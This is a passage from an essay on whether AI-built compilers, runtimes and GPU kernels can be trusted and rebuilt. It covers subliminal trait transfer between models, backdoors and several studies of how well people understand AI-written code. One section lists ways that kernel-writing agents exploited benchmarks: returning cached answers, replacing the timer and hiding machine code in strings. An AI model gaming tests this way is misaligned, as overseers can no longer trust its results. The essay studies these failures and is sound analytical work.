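Such data is common in the later stages of training, when developers turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. In its Nemotron-4 340B technical report (2024), NVIDIA wrote that models had generated more than 98% of the data for this stage. Lambert, Morrison, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write many of the answers in the training data for *Tülu 3*, and the instruction-following versions of OLMo 2 use a similar recipe. These examples show that data from a closed model can enter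 even one of the most open releases, but a few individual projects can't establish how common this is among open models.

How much training data people could recover depends on the teacher, the model that wrote it. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its R1 model. It didn't publish the examples, but it did publish R1's weights, so anyone can generate similar ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-4o, because its weights are secret. If GPT-4o's answers in an open dataset disappeared, outsiders would have to use a different teacher or ask people to write new answers.

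People can read these examples, unlike a compiler binary, but reading may not reveal everything a student model will learn from them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) instructed a version of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

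The same effect appeared with other animals and with computer code in place of numbers. A teacher model trained to behave harmfully also passed on some of that behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same or very similar weights. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass its preferences to Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result for a teacher and student that start with identical weights. If the teacher takes one very small training step and the student then takes one small step towards imitating it, on any inputs, the student can't move in the opposite direction from the teacher. The proof doesn't cover long training runs, but it helps explain why unrelated data can carry a trait.

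Developers meet this condition whenever they train a model on the output of a modified copy of itself, which is a normal way to improve a model. The condition doesn't apply to traits that show in the text, such as opinions or writing style, which a student model from any family can learn.

### The comparison with a self-copying compiler

Thompson's compiler inserted a back door into its successor even though the successor's source was clean. A teacher model can likewise pass a trait to a student model through data that looks clean. In both cases, people who inspect the source or the training data may find nothing wrong, and the problem comes from an earlier compiler or model that the finished product no longer needs in order to run.

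The remedy is similar too. Wheeler recommended checking a compiler with a second one of separate origin, and developers can choose a teacher that doesn't share the student's starting weights. But even if two teachers are sound, their students will differ in many harmless ways, so developers can't finish the check by comparing bits, as Wheeler did, and would have to know which trait to look for.

Traits also survive less well than the comparison implies. Thompson's backdoor copied itself exactly, so the tenth generation could be as compromised as the first. Cloud and colleagues measured transfer from one teacher to one student, and the student acquired the trait only partly. Nothing in their teachers ensured that a student would pass the trait on. Further training on other data might weaken the trait, as it gradually weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors.

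Developers can also leave the chain more easily, without an equivalent of mrustc or Camlboot, because training a language model requires only text, and people have written a great deal of it. Somebody who distrusts every existing model can train a new one on books and web pages from before 2020, but that data would lack more recent knowledge and the examples that make current models good at following instructions. People would have to write replacements, or accept a teacher model as a seed and archive its weights with the data.

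## Toolchain code written by AI

Language models now write toolchain code as well as training data. By late 2026 they had produced a C compiler, a deep-learning runtime and large numbers of GPU kernels. People can read this code, unlike model weights, but in some of these projects they accepted it without reading every change.

### A C compiler from 16 agents

In February 2026 Anthropic published a C compiler that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had written in about 100,000 lines of Rust. According to Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents worked on it in parallel for two weeks, which cost just under $20,000. They had no internet access, and the compiler uses no outside code except Rust's standard library.

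Carlini designed the tests and the working environment and left the code to the agents. Each agent worked in a loop:

1. It copied the shared code, chose a task and added a small text file to claim it, so that no other agent would do the same work.
2. It did the task, merged its changes with those of the other agents and uploaded the result.
3. A new session began, which knew about earlier work only from the code and notes that previous sessions had left.

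The 16 agents ran for nearly 2,000 sessions. They got stuck compiling Linux because they all kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A test compiled a random selection of Linux's files with Claude's compiler and the rest, which were most of them, with GCC. If the resulting system failed, the test recompiled some of the selected files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let different agents fix different bugs.

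The finished compiler can build a working Linux for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, as well as several databases and the game Doom. It passes about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. However, Linux starts on x86 with 16-bit code that must fit into 32 KB. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 KB, so it calls GCC for that code. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, because Claude's own were still buggy. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler's programs run slower than those GCC compiles with none.

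### A runtime and GPU kernels

A month earlier, NVIDIA researchers had released a small counterpart to PyTorch. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote it in about two months. The software has about 202,000 lines of code, including 54,000 lines of tests. People set the goals and priorities, but they didn't review individual changes or run the tests. The agents kept a change if the software still built and passed its tests.

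Three small models trained with VibeTensor improved in much the same way as with PyTorch, but training took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long. One cause was a lock that prevents conflicts by allowing only one calculation of weight adjustments at a time, which can leave fast GPU kernels idle. Xu and colleagues call this a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that work well separately perform poorly together. They advise against using VibeTensor in production. It requires NVIDIA's CUDA tools, so it replaces PyTorch but none of the closed layers underneath.

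Some AI-written GPU kernels are already in production. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that continuously writes Triton kernels for the company's recommendation models and makes operations 1.25 to 17 times faster. Agents can also compete with experts. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team won three awards in a contest with 245 submissions, using GPU kernels that no person had written or edited. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), people also edited no code, but they had to redirect agents that got stuck.

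*When AI Starts Writing Systems Code*, an invited talk at MLSys, is less optimistic. Its abstract states that very few AI-generated GPU kernels are reliable enough for production without significant human supervision. This doesn't contradict Meta's experience, since Meta also developed ways to validate its GPU kernels and diagnose failures.

### Prompts or code as source

People wrote the prompts for Claude's compiler, and agents wrote the Rust code. Either could count as the source.

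The argument for treating the prompts as source code is that source is the form people prefer to modify. If developers change a program by editing their instructions and having agents rewrite the code, they may never edit the code themselves. By that argument, the code is generated output, like a `configure` script, and live-bootstrap's rule against pre-generated files would exclude it.

To rebuild the compiler from its prompts, somebody would also need the model's weights, the software that ran it, the random numbers used to choose each word, the tests and the copy of GCC that served as a reference. They would need a record of the order in which the agents claimed tasks and merged their work, too, because each session started from what the others had done. Outsiders can't get Opus 4.6's weights. If Anthropic ran the same prompts again without keeping all these details the same, it would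 get a different compiler. That compiler might be just as good, but Anthropic couldn't use it to confirm that nobody had altered the first one.

One reason to treat the code as source is that the agents added each new feature by reading and changing the existing Rust code, rather than regenerating the compiler from the prompt. Another is that an auditor can look for a back door in the code without knowing who or what wrote it. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the compiler's design in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) by reading the published code, its design documents and its history of changes. People who treat the code as source would have to keep all three, along with the tests and a Rust compiler that can build the code.

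There is a stronger case for accepting the code of Claude's compiler than for accepting a `configure` script. Builders can regenerate the script if it is excluded, but no shorter file determines the compiler, so excluding its code would leave nothing to build from. The code could still fail live-bootstrap's standard of auditable, preferably human-written source, because one person would struggle to check 100,000 lines.

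The prompts are worth keeping because they record what people asked the model for, which an auditor needs to know to judge the code. They would matter more if a team discarded its code and had a model write it all again for each release, because the specification and the model would then be the inputs to the build and the code only a product of it.

### Tests with a tolerance

Compiler tests can usually be exact, since a compiled program either prints the right answer or doesn't. Passing them is good evidence that the compiler will handle similar programs correctly. Lattner found several design choices in Claude's compiler that seemed aimed at passing tests rather than handling C in general, and he doubts that it will work well on programs very different from the tests.

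GPU kernels are harder to test because correct ones can add numbers in different orders and get slightly different results. Testers therefore compare the output *o* with a reference result *r* and accept it if

|*o* − *r*| ≤ *atol* + *rtol* × |*r*|

Here *atol* is an absolute tolerance and *rtol* is a relative one. PyTorch's default *rtol* is 0.016 for bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, so a result of 1.01 passes a test whose expected value is 1.

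*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) shows that no fixed tolerance suits every input. For one operation, correct GPU kernels needed a tolerance 20 times as large on difficult inputs as on ordinary ones. A tolerance that accepts all the correct results can therefore hide real faults on ordinary inputs. In a test for vLLM, a program that runs language models, developers had set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5. The test missed a bug that used the wrong place in memory, partly because the tolerances were so loose and partly because it checked only a small part of the output.

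Strict tolerances can also reject correct code. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of Shi's test runs of correct GPU kernels from the Liger library, often because the reference was less accurate than the kernel. From the histories of 11 libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. Many of these kernels are hand-written, so the problem isn't specific to AI-written code.

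Tests of AI-written GPU kernels are often also weak because they use only one input size. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted typical mistakes to find out what such tests miss. One was in softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. A GPU kernel handles scores in blocks and fills any empty places in a block. The filler should be minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, but the faulty version used 0, whose exponential is 1.

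Suppose a block of four holds three scores, all 0. Each score should get a probability of 1/3, but the filler in the fourth place raises the total from 3 to 4, so each gets 1/4. With 256 scores there are no empty places and the answer is correct, so a test that uses only 256 scores will never find the fault. In Sarkar's main experiment, all nine faulty versions passed the usual kind of test, while tests with varied sizes and a more precise reference caught all nine. This shows that the usual tests can miss such mistakes, but not that AI makes them often.

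Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined real AI output. They took 2,638 GPU kernels that a public system had already accepted and applied stricter checks:

| Result | Share of the 2,638 GPU kernels |
|---|---|
| Broke at least one rule | 62.1% |
| Failed a check that involves no tolerance, such as giving the same bits five times in a row | 39.5% |
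| Failed such a check even when Shah and Shrestha left out the one for infinities and invalid numbers | 8.7% |

Most of the failures without a tolerance involved infinities and "not a number", a marker for an invalid result. Both are often signs of an earlier error, and many GPU kernels replaced them with ordinary numbers. Shah and Shrestha argue that these failures count even if nobody designed the kernels for such inputs, because each kernel was supposed to be a direct replacement for a particular piece of PyTorch code, which passes these values on. This is reasonable, but 8.7% is the safer figure for someone who cares only about ordinary inputs. The kernels came from a collection of training examples, so neither figure is an estimate for production code.

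Shi's program tests a GPU kernel by calculating how large an error a correct kernel could make on each input. It caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while fixed tolerances caught 59 to 83. If GPU kernels used exact sums, like those of Rhyner and colleagues, testers could require identical output bits.

### GPU kernels that exploit the test

An agent that gets a reward for fast, correct GPU kernels can also exploit the test. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, ran an AI system on 235 GPU programming problems at NVIDIA and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for this. Among the tricks they saw were:

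- calculating the answer during the correctness check, then returning a stored copy during the speed measurement
- using 16-bit arithmetic for a 32-bit task and converting the result back
- replacing the function that measures time
- hiding ready-made machine code in a long string of text, which the program loaded when it ran.

They responded with fresh inputs for each trial, tighter tolerances and a language model that checks the code for signs of cheating. People also review any submission before it becomes a new baseline.

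Some tricks depend on the test's tolerance for small errors. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), an agent's code returned a stored answer whenever a new input had the same memory address as an earlier one. The stored answer had been computed from different data, but it was occasionally close enough to the correct answer to pass.

Testing the output can't detect every trick, because some tricks produce correct answers. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes code that called PyTorch's original operation and then passed the result through a GPU kernel that only copied it. Someone who wanted to replace the closed cuDNN library might accept such code and still depend on cuDNN through PyTorch. Rebuilding on a machine without cuDNN would expose the dependency.

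The hidden machine code is a more serious problem for bootstrapping. It sits inside a text file, but it isn't source, whether people count the prompts or the program text as source. Builders who forbid binaries therefore have to search text files for machine code too.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Testers could also have several models write the same program and compare the results. This works best if the models make different mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether they do by repeating Knight and Leveson's 1980s experiment. They gave agents the original specification of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the entry tests.

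On a million random inputs, 27 of these programs made no mistakes. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, although only about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using another company's agent often didn't prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

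Most of the faults involved checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are almost in a straight line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that can contain them.

Comparing programs is still useful. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems and found a smaller benefit. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when one model had written all five.

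It isn't clear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that on programming tasks, the failures of stronger models differed more from those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. The programming study is closer to the task of writing a compiler, but many of its models were small or old.

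### An AI-written compiler as the second compiler

Claude's compiler might seem too closely related to GCC to serve as the second compiler in diverse double-compiling. Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into Rust from its training data, and the agents that wrote the compiler also used GCC to find their bugs.

Neither connection is likely to pass on a back door like Thompson's. Such a back door would exist only in GCC's binary, while Claude would have learned from GCC's source. During testing, the agents learned whether Linux worked, which wouldn't reveal hidden instructions either. An AI-written compiler can therefore be a useful check on an older compiler's binary even if it borrows that compiler's design.

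Claude's compiler has practical limits in this role. It compiles only C, so it can't compile a modern GCC, which is written in C++. It might work for TinyCC or GCC 4.7.4, but Carlini doesn't list either among the programs it has compiled. People would also have to replace GCC's assembler and linker, which both sides of the comparison would otherwise share, and they would need a trusted Rust compiler to build Claude's compiler.

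If AI wrote both compilers, they may share translation mistakes that the final comparison can't reveal. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that choosing models from two companies isn't enough to rule this out. Someone could also tamper with a model so that it writes the same back door into the source of every compiler, and the comparison wouldn't reveal that either.

A version of TinyCC that people have built up from hex0 would be a better second compiler for testing an AI-written compiler whose source is in C, because people designed TinyCC before these models existed. Another AI-written compiler is more useful as an additional check. At $20,000 or less, many organisations could now afford the secret second compiler that Wheeler suggested.

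### Three kinds of rebuild

"People can rebuild an AI-built toolchain" can mean three things, depending on who does the work:

| Kind of rebuild | Rules | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| From AI-written source | People run the build without using AI, but the source may include AI-written code | The files are complete, and people no longer need the model that wrote them |
| With AI help | People direct agents, which may repair the build or write missing parts | People can restore the toolchain as long as they have a working model |
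| By writing replacements | People write the parts themselves, without AI | People still have the skills to make those parts |

Rebuilding from AI-written source is the easiest kind of rebuild. Anyone with a suitable Rust compiler could probably build Claude's compiler with a few commands. Being able to do this is useful protection against losing access to Claude, but the person who runs the commands may be unable to fix anything that breaks.

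A rebuild with AI help is closest to how many programmers now work. However, the model needs drivers, libraries and GPU kernels to run. If people have lost these, they can't use the model to recover them unless they have stored a working copy of everything it needs. The organisers should therefore name the model and count it, together with the software that runs it, as a seed.

People who use AI agents in a rebuild should check what the agents did. Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats" when the compiler it wrote calls GCC for the 16-bit code. That was acceptable in his project, but it would break the rules of a rebuild meant to work without GCC.

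People who write replacements for AI-written code could translate it line by line and copy its mistakes if they are allowed to read it. Working only from a specification and tests is harder, but it shows more skill and produces a more independent version to compare with the original. Even then, a successful replacement is evidence only about the parts that people wrote.

People couldn't replace all the code as fast as agents write it. An expert took nearly two months to write Camlboot's 6,300 or so lines, while agents wrote all of VibeTensor in about the same time. A realistic test would therefore cover only a few parts, which the organisers could choose at random and at short notice so that nobody can prepare for just those parts.

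The replacements can also be simpler and slower than the originals. Many GPU kernels already have a simple version in the PyTorch code that testers use as a reference. If the fast version fails or becomes suspect, people can go back to this slower one. But the reference may come from AI too. For NVIDIA's benchmark, a language model produced the reference programs from existing AI models, and experts then reviewed them.

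## Rebuilding and understanding

Someone who writes a GPU kernel from its specification, without AI, must understand what it does. But rebuilding the whole toolchain from source that anyone can read doesn't necessarily show that people understand it.

This conclusion does not follow, because people can rebuild a system without understanding it. A build script does the same thing whoever starts it, even someone who has never programmed. Readable source code adds little support, since people could read it but may not have.

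### Running, repairing, changing and explaining

People can know a piece of software in several ways. Take the GPU kernel for softmax, which fills the empty places in a block of scores with minus infinity:

| What a person knows | What they can do with the softmax GPU kernel |
|---|---|
| How to run the build | Type the command and compare the hash |
| How to repair the build | Find out that a new compiler has renamed an option, and correct the instructions |
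| How to change the program | Make it accept a new number format and still give correct answers |
| Why the program is designed as it is | Explain why the filler is minus infinity and not 0 |

A smooth rebuild requires only the knowledge in the top row. If something breaks and people fix it themselves, they also show that they can repair that part of the build, but they might still not know why the filler is minus infinity. A programmer who didn't know could replace it with 0 to make the code look simpler. The new version would build without errors and pass any test that used only full blocks.

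### Naur on what programmers know

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the most important result of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, calls this knowledge a theory, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur argues that programmers with the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond what any document records:

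- explain which part of the real world each part of the program deals with
- justify why each part is the way it is
- work out how a new requirement best fits into the existing design.

One of his two examples is a compiler that one group of programmers, A, had written for one computer and that another group, B, wanted to extend and move to a different one. A gave B the annotated source, long written discussions of the design, and advice. Even so, several of B's major proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length. B's additions would have worked but would have ruined the design. A's members saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure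 useless.

The other example is a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it for years, and they needed only the annotated source and their own knowledge. Programmers at the individual sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

Naur's explanation is that changing a program well depends on seeing how a new requirement resembles something the program already does. He argues that nobody can write down rules for recognising such resemblances, any more than for recognising faces.

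Naur calls a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when they need to change it. They could keep rebuilding it bit for bit as long as the source and tools survive. Naur considers it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone. He advises a new team to discard the old program and solve the original problem afresh, which he expects to cost no more than reviving the old program.

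His evidence is thin, because both examples come from his own experience or that of people he spoke to, and neither includes a comparison. Naur himself criticises advocates of programming methods for not running controlled experiments. Some readers also think he underestimates how much the program itself can convey. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics had hoped the essay would argue that a program's structure expresses its makers' theory. The compiler example gives this view some support, since the structure was still visible ten years later.

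Naur's "strictly impossible" also seems too strong. Chris Lattner worked out many of the design choices in Claude's C compiler from its code, documents and history. Naur accepts that a new team can build a theory of an old program, though it may differ from the original and fit the code badly. For people who have to repair a toolchain, a different theory is good enough if it works. The weaker claim that documents convey a design slowly and incompletely fits both of Naur's examples, and it is enough to undermine the inference that people who can rebuild a toolchain understand it.

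Naur assumed that the original programmers had the theory of their program, which may not be true of AI-written code. No person wrote Claude's compiler, and the agents that wrote it had only what earlier sessions had left behind to work from. Even if it builds perfectly, such a program is dead in Naur's sense from the day it is finished until someone like Lattner studies it.

### Faults that readers missed

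The xz attacker hid the backdoor in files that nobody expected to read. Serious faults have also survived for years in ordinary, readable source.

In September 2006 Debian accidentally removed most of the randomness from the secret keys its users were creating. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, collects unpredictable data in a pool and derives random numbers from it. Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, warned that OpenSSL was using memory that no program had filled in. The warnings pointed to two nearly identical lines of code. One was unimportant, but the other added all new data to the pool, including the truly random data.

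According to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008), Debian's maintainer knew he didn't understand the code, so he asked on OpenSSL's mailing list about removing both lines. Someone who appeared to be an OpenSSL developer answered, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." After the change, the only input that still varied much was the number Linux assigns to each running program. The program that makes keys for remote logins could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys of any given type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

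The fault remained for almost two years. A rebuild with a matching hash would have contained it too. Testing didn't help either, because each sequence of numbers looked random even though different computers could produce the same one. Cox couldn't think of a plausible test that would have found it. According to a comment on his article, the developer Luciano Bello discovered it by accident when he needed a lot of prime numbers and kept getting duplicates.

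The maintainer could build OpenSSL and change it, but he didn't know what one line was for. OpenSSL's developers presumably did know, but Cox thinks they probably answered the maintainer without looking up which lines he meant. Understanding the code isn't enough if the person who understands it never examines the change.

Heartbleed, another fault in OpenSSL, lasted from 2012 to 2014. To check that a connection still works, a computer can send a server a short message and ask for it back. The request includes a number for the message's length, but OpenSSL didn't check it against the real length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords. A second developer had reviewed the code before it was added to OpenSSL.

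Those were honest mistakes, whereas the Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write code that looks innocent but secretly does harm. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) describes a year with more than 40 entries. The task was based on nuclear disarmament inspections, in which a program compares a scan of a warhead's radiation with a reference pattern and reports only whether they match, so that the scan reveals no secrets. Entrants had to make the program accept a fake under conditions that the inspected country could arrange.

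About a third of the entries relied on "not a number", the marker for an invalid result. A program might end by rejecting the warhead if its similarity score is below a threshold and accepting it otherwise. In C, such a comparison is false when the score is invalid, so the program accepts the warhead.

Linus Åkesson won with a program of about 60 lines in which the name `float_t` means an 8-byte number in one file and a 4-byte number in another. One file passes a list of 8-byte numbers to the other, which reads each as two 4-byte numbers. As a result, the program compares only the first half of the radiation pattern, and large and small values look much more alike than they are. A country could remove most of the plutonium and add another material that emits radiation in the half that the program doesn't compare. Apart from the mismatch in `float_t`, the code compares two patterns in a standard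 way.

The contest shows that short, clear code can hide a serious fault, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers would miss one. Unlike reviewers of ordinary code, the judges knew that every entry contained a trick.

### How long it would take to read everything

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year, which comes to 300,000 lines a year. The rate and the hours are both assumptions, and the results change in proportion to each.

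| Software | Size | Time for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | 11.4 million lines of code | 38 years |
| Linux 7.2 | 43 million lines, including comments and blank lines | 143 years |
| PyTorch | 1.19 million lines of code, without tests | 4 years |

The GCC figure comes from Open Hub, a site that analyses open-source projects, and the Linux figure from Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). The PyTorch figure comes from an undated analysis, *pytorch / pytorch*, so the current total may be higher. Totals also vary with the counting method, and OSTechNix got results from about 40.4 to 43.2 million lines when it ran several counting tools on Linux 7.2.

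A reviewer could skip some of this code, such as GCC's compilers for languages like Ada and Go, and the drivers that make up much of Linux but support hardware the reviewer's computer lacks. GCC's C and C++ files alone would still take about 23 years to read. Even someone who read ten times as fast would need more than 18 years for all three projects, not counting LLVM, Python or the numerical libraries.

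A team of 185 people could finish reading the code in a year. Each of them would have read about half a percent of it, and some faults are visible only to someone who knows two distant parts. If two reviewers each read one of Åkesson's files, neither would see anything wrong. The code would also have changed by the time the team finished. At this rate, one person would need eight months to read VibeTensor, which AI agents wrote in about two months.

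Orians estimates that one person can check the seed at the start of the chain by hand in about two days. That person could then explain what every byte of it does, which nobody can do for GCC.

### What the builders of a bootstrap path understood

Supporters of bootstrapping could reply that somebody had to create the bootstrap path, and had to understand it to do so. This is largely true, as Courant and colleagues' work on OCaml showed. Guix's developers write that people once considered a bootstrap from source alone impossible. The developers had to find out what each stage needed from the one before it and repair whatever was missing.

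Their success is good evidence about what they understood at the time. It shows more about their understanding of how the stages connect than of the stages themselves, since developers can learn which old version of GCC will compile with TinyCC without knowing how GCC optimises a loop.

People who run the recipe later don't have to repeat any of that work. When Guix released its bootstrap in 2023, any user could type `guix pull` to get more than 22,000 linked packages built on it. If somebody repeats the build in 2040, they will show that the recipe still works, but the only people known to have understood it will be those who wrote it, who may have retired by then.

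The knowledge can spread if the builders teach it. Guix reported that the bootstrapping community's chat channel had about 100 people in 2023, six years after the community had two members. Reading the chat is a weaker substitute for the training Naur would want, in which newcomers work on the program alongside people who already understand it, as music students learn by playing under a teacher's guidance.

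### How well people understand code AI wrote for them

Programmers who direct AI agents are more involved with the code than someone who runs a finished build recipe, but they don't write it themselves. Several recent experiments measured how much they understand.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one program alone and one with the help of a chatbot. For the third task, they only read the description. They then had to find, without warning, faults that the researchers had planted in both of their programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task.

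| Code | Planted faults found | Estimated time per fault | Found faults that participants attributed to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 59.3% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 34.3% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | Not reported |

People understood code they had written with the chatbot less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than unfamiliar code. Using the chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming but added half a minute to the search for faults. The added time could be far greater in a large system, since each program here was a single short routine and participants searched it in the same session. People who kept more of the chatbot's lines, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find the faults.

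Coding agents leave even less for the user to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code. When all the students had to extend their games without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, although they had started with better code.

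The agent's users had no such deficit on one type of question, which asked how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed. People who maintain a toolchain constantly need to make such predictions. But Balepur and colleagues asked each student at most three of these questions, so the result is weak evidence that the agent's users keep this skill.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn new skills while AI helps them. Fifty-two developers completed two tasks with a Python library they had not used before, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Scores also seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The researchers identified six patterns of use. Average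 scores ranged from 65% to 86% for the three patterns in which people asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking for themselves, and from 24% to 39% for the other three.

A person can also produce working code without understanding it, or understand a solution that doesn't work. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use an agent to add features to an unfamiliar program, then asked them to explain their solutions. For eight of them, the quality of the explanation matched the test results. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and one failed most of them but explained the solution well. In an earlier experiment, *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque, 2025), an AI assistant made students better at completing tasks in an existing program without improving their understanding of it.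 Students who understood the program better went back to inspect code they had just written 4.7 times as often as the others.

AI can also help people understand code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that shows short explanations next to newly generated code. Programmers who used Ivie answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly, compared with 65.0% for those using an ordinary chatbot. The harm in the other experiments may therefore come largely from how people use AI, and better tools could reduce it.

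All of these experiments used small programs, and several relied on students or on models that are now old. None involved a compiler or a GPU kernel. Newer agents could make the problem worse, because people have fewer reasons to look at code that works the first time.

### Testing understanding directly

If organisers want to know whether people understand a toolchain, they can test this separately from the rebuild.

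**Predicting the effects of changes.** The organisers choose a small change to the source, such as deleting a line, and ask people what will happen, then make the change to check their answers. Asking what would happen to users' keys without a certain line of OpenSSL could have exposed Debian's mistake before the release. The answers need to be hard to guess. If people say whether each of 20 changes will break a program, and half of the changes do, someone who tosses a coin for each answer has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. Asking for the reason as well makes guessing harder.

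**Finding planted faults.** The organisers hide faults in a copy of the source and count how many of them reviewers find. The count can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose reviewers find 15 of 20 planted faults and six real ones that nobody knew about. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about three quarters of the real faults too, so there were about eight and about two remain. This estimate will be too low if the planted faults are easy to find, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, so some should resemble the entries in the Underhanded C Contest. The organisers should also count false alarms. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, 12.7% of the places people marked in unfamiliar code were not faults, compared with about 3% in their own programs.

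**Writing a replacement from a specification.** People write a replacement program without seeing the original code, and the organisers compare the two programs on inputs that the writers haven't seen. This is close to what Naur recommended for dead programs. It's the most demanding of the three tests, but it measures understanding of the problem more than understanding of the existing code. Someone could write a correct softmax GPU kernel and still not know why the original divides the work among threads as it does. The organisers could then show them the original, ask them to explain each important difference, and check the explanations by changing the original and running it.

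People should take all three tests without AI. Agents can already find faults and write replacements, so a person could otherwise pass by copying an agent's answers.
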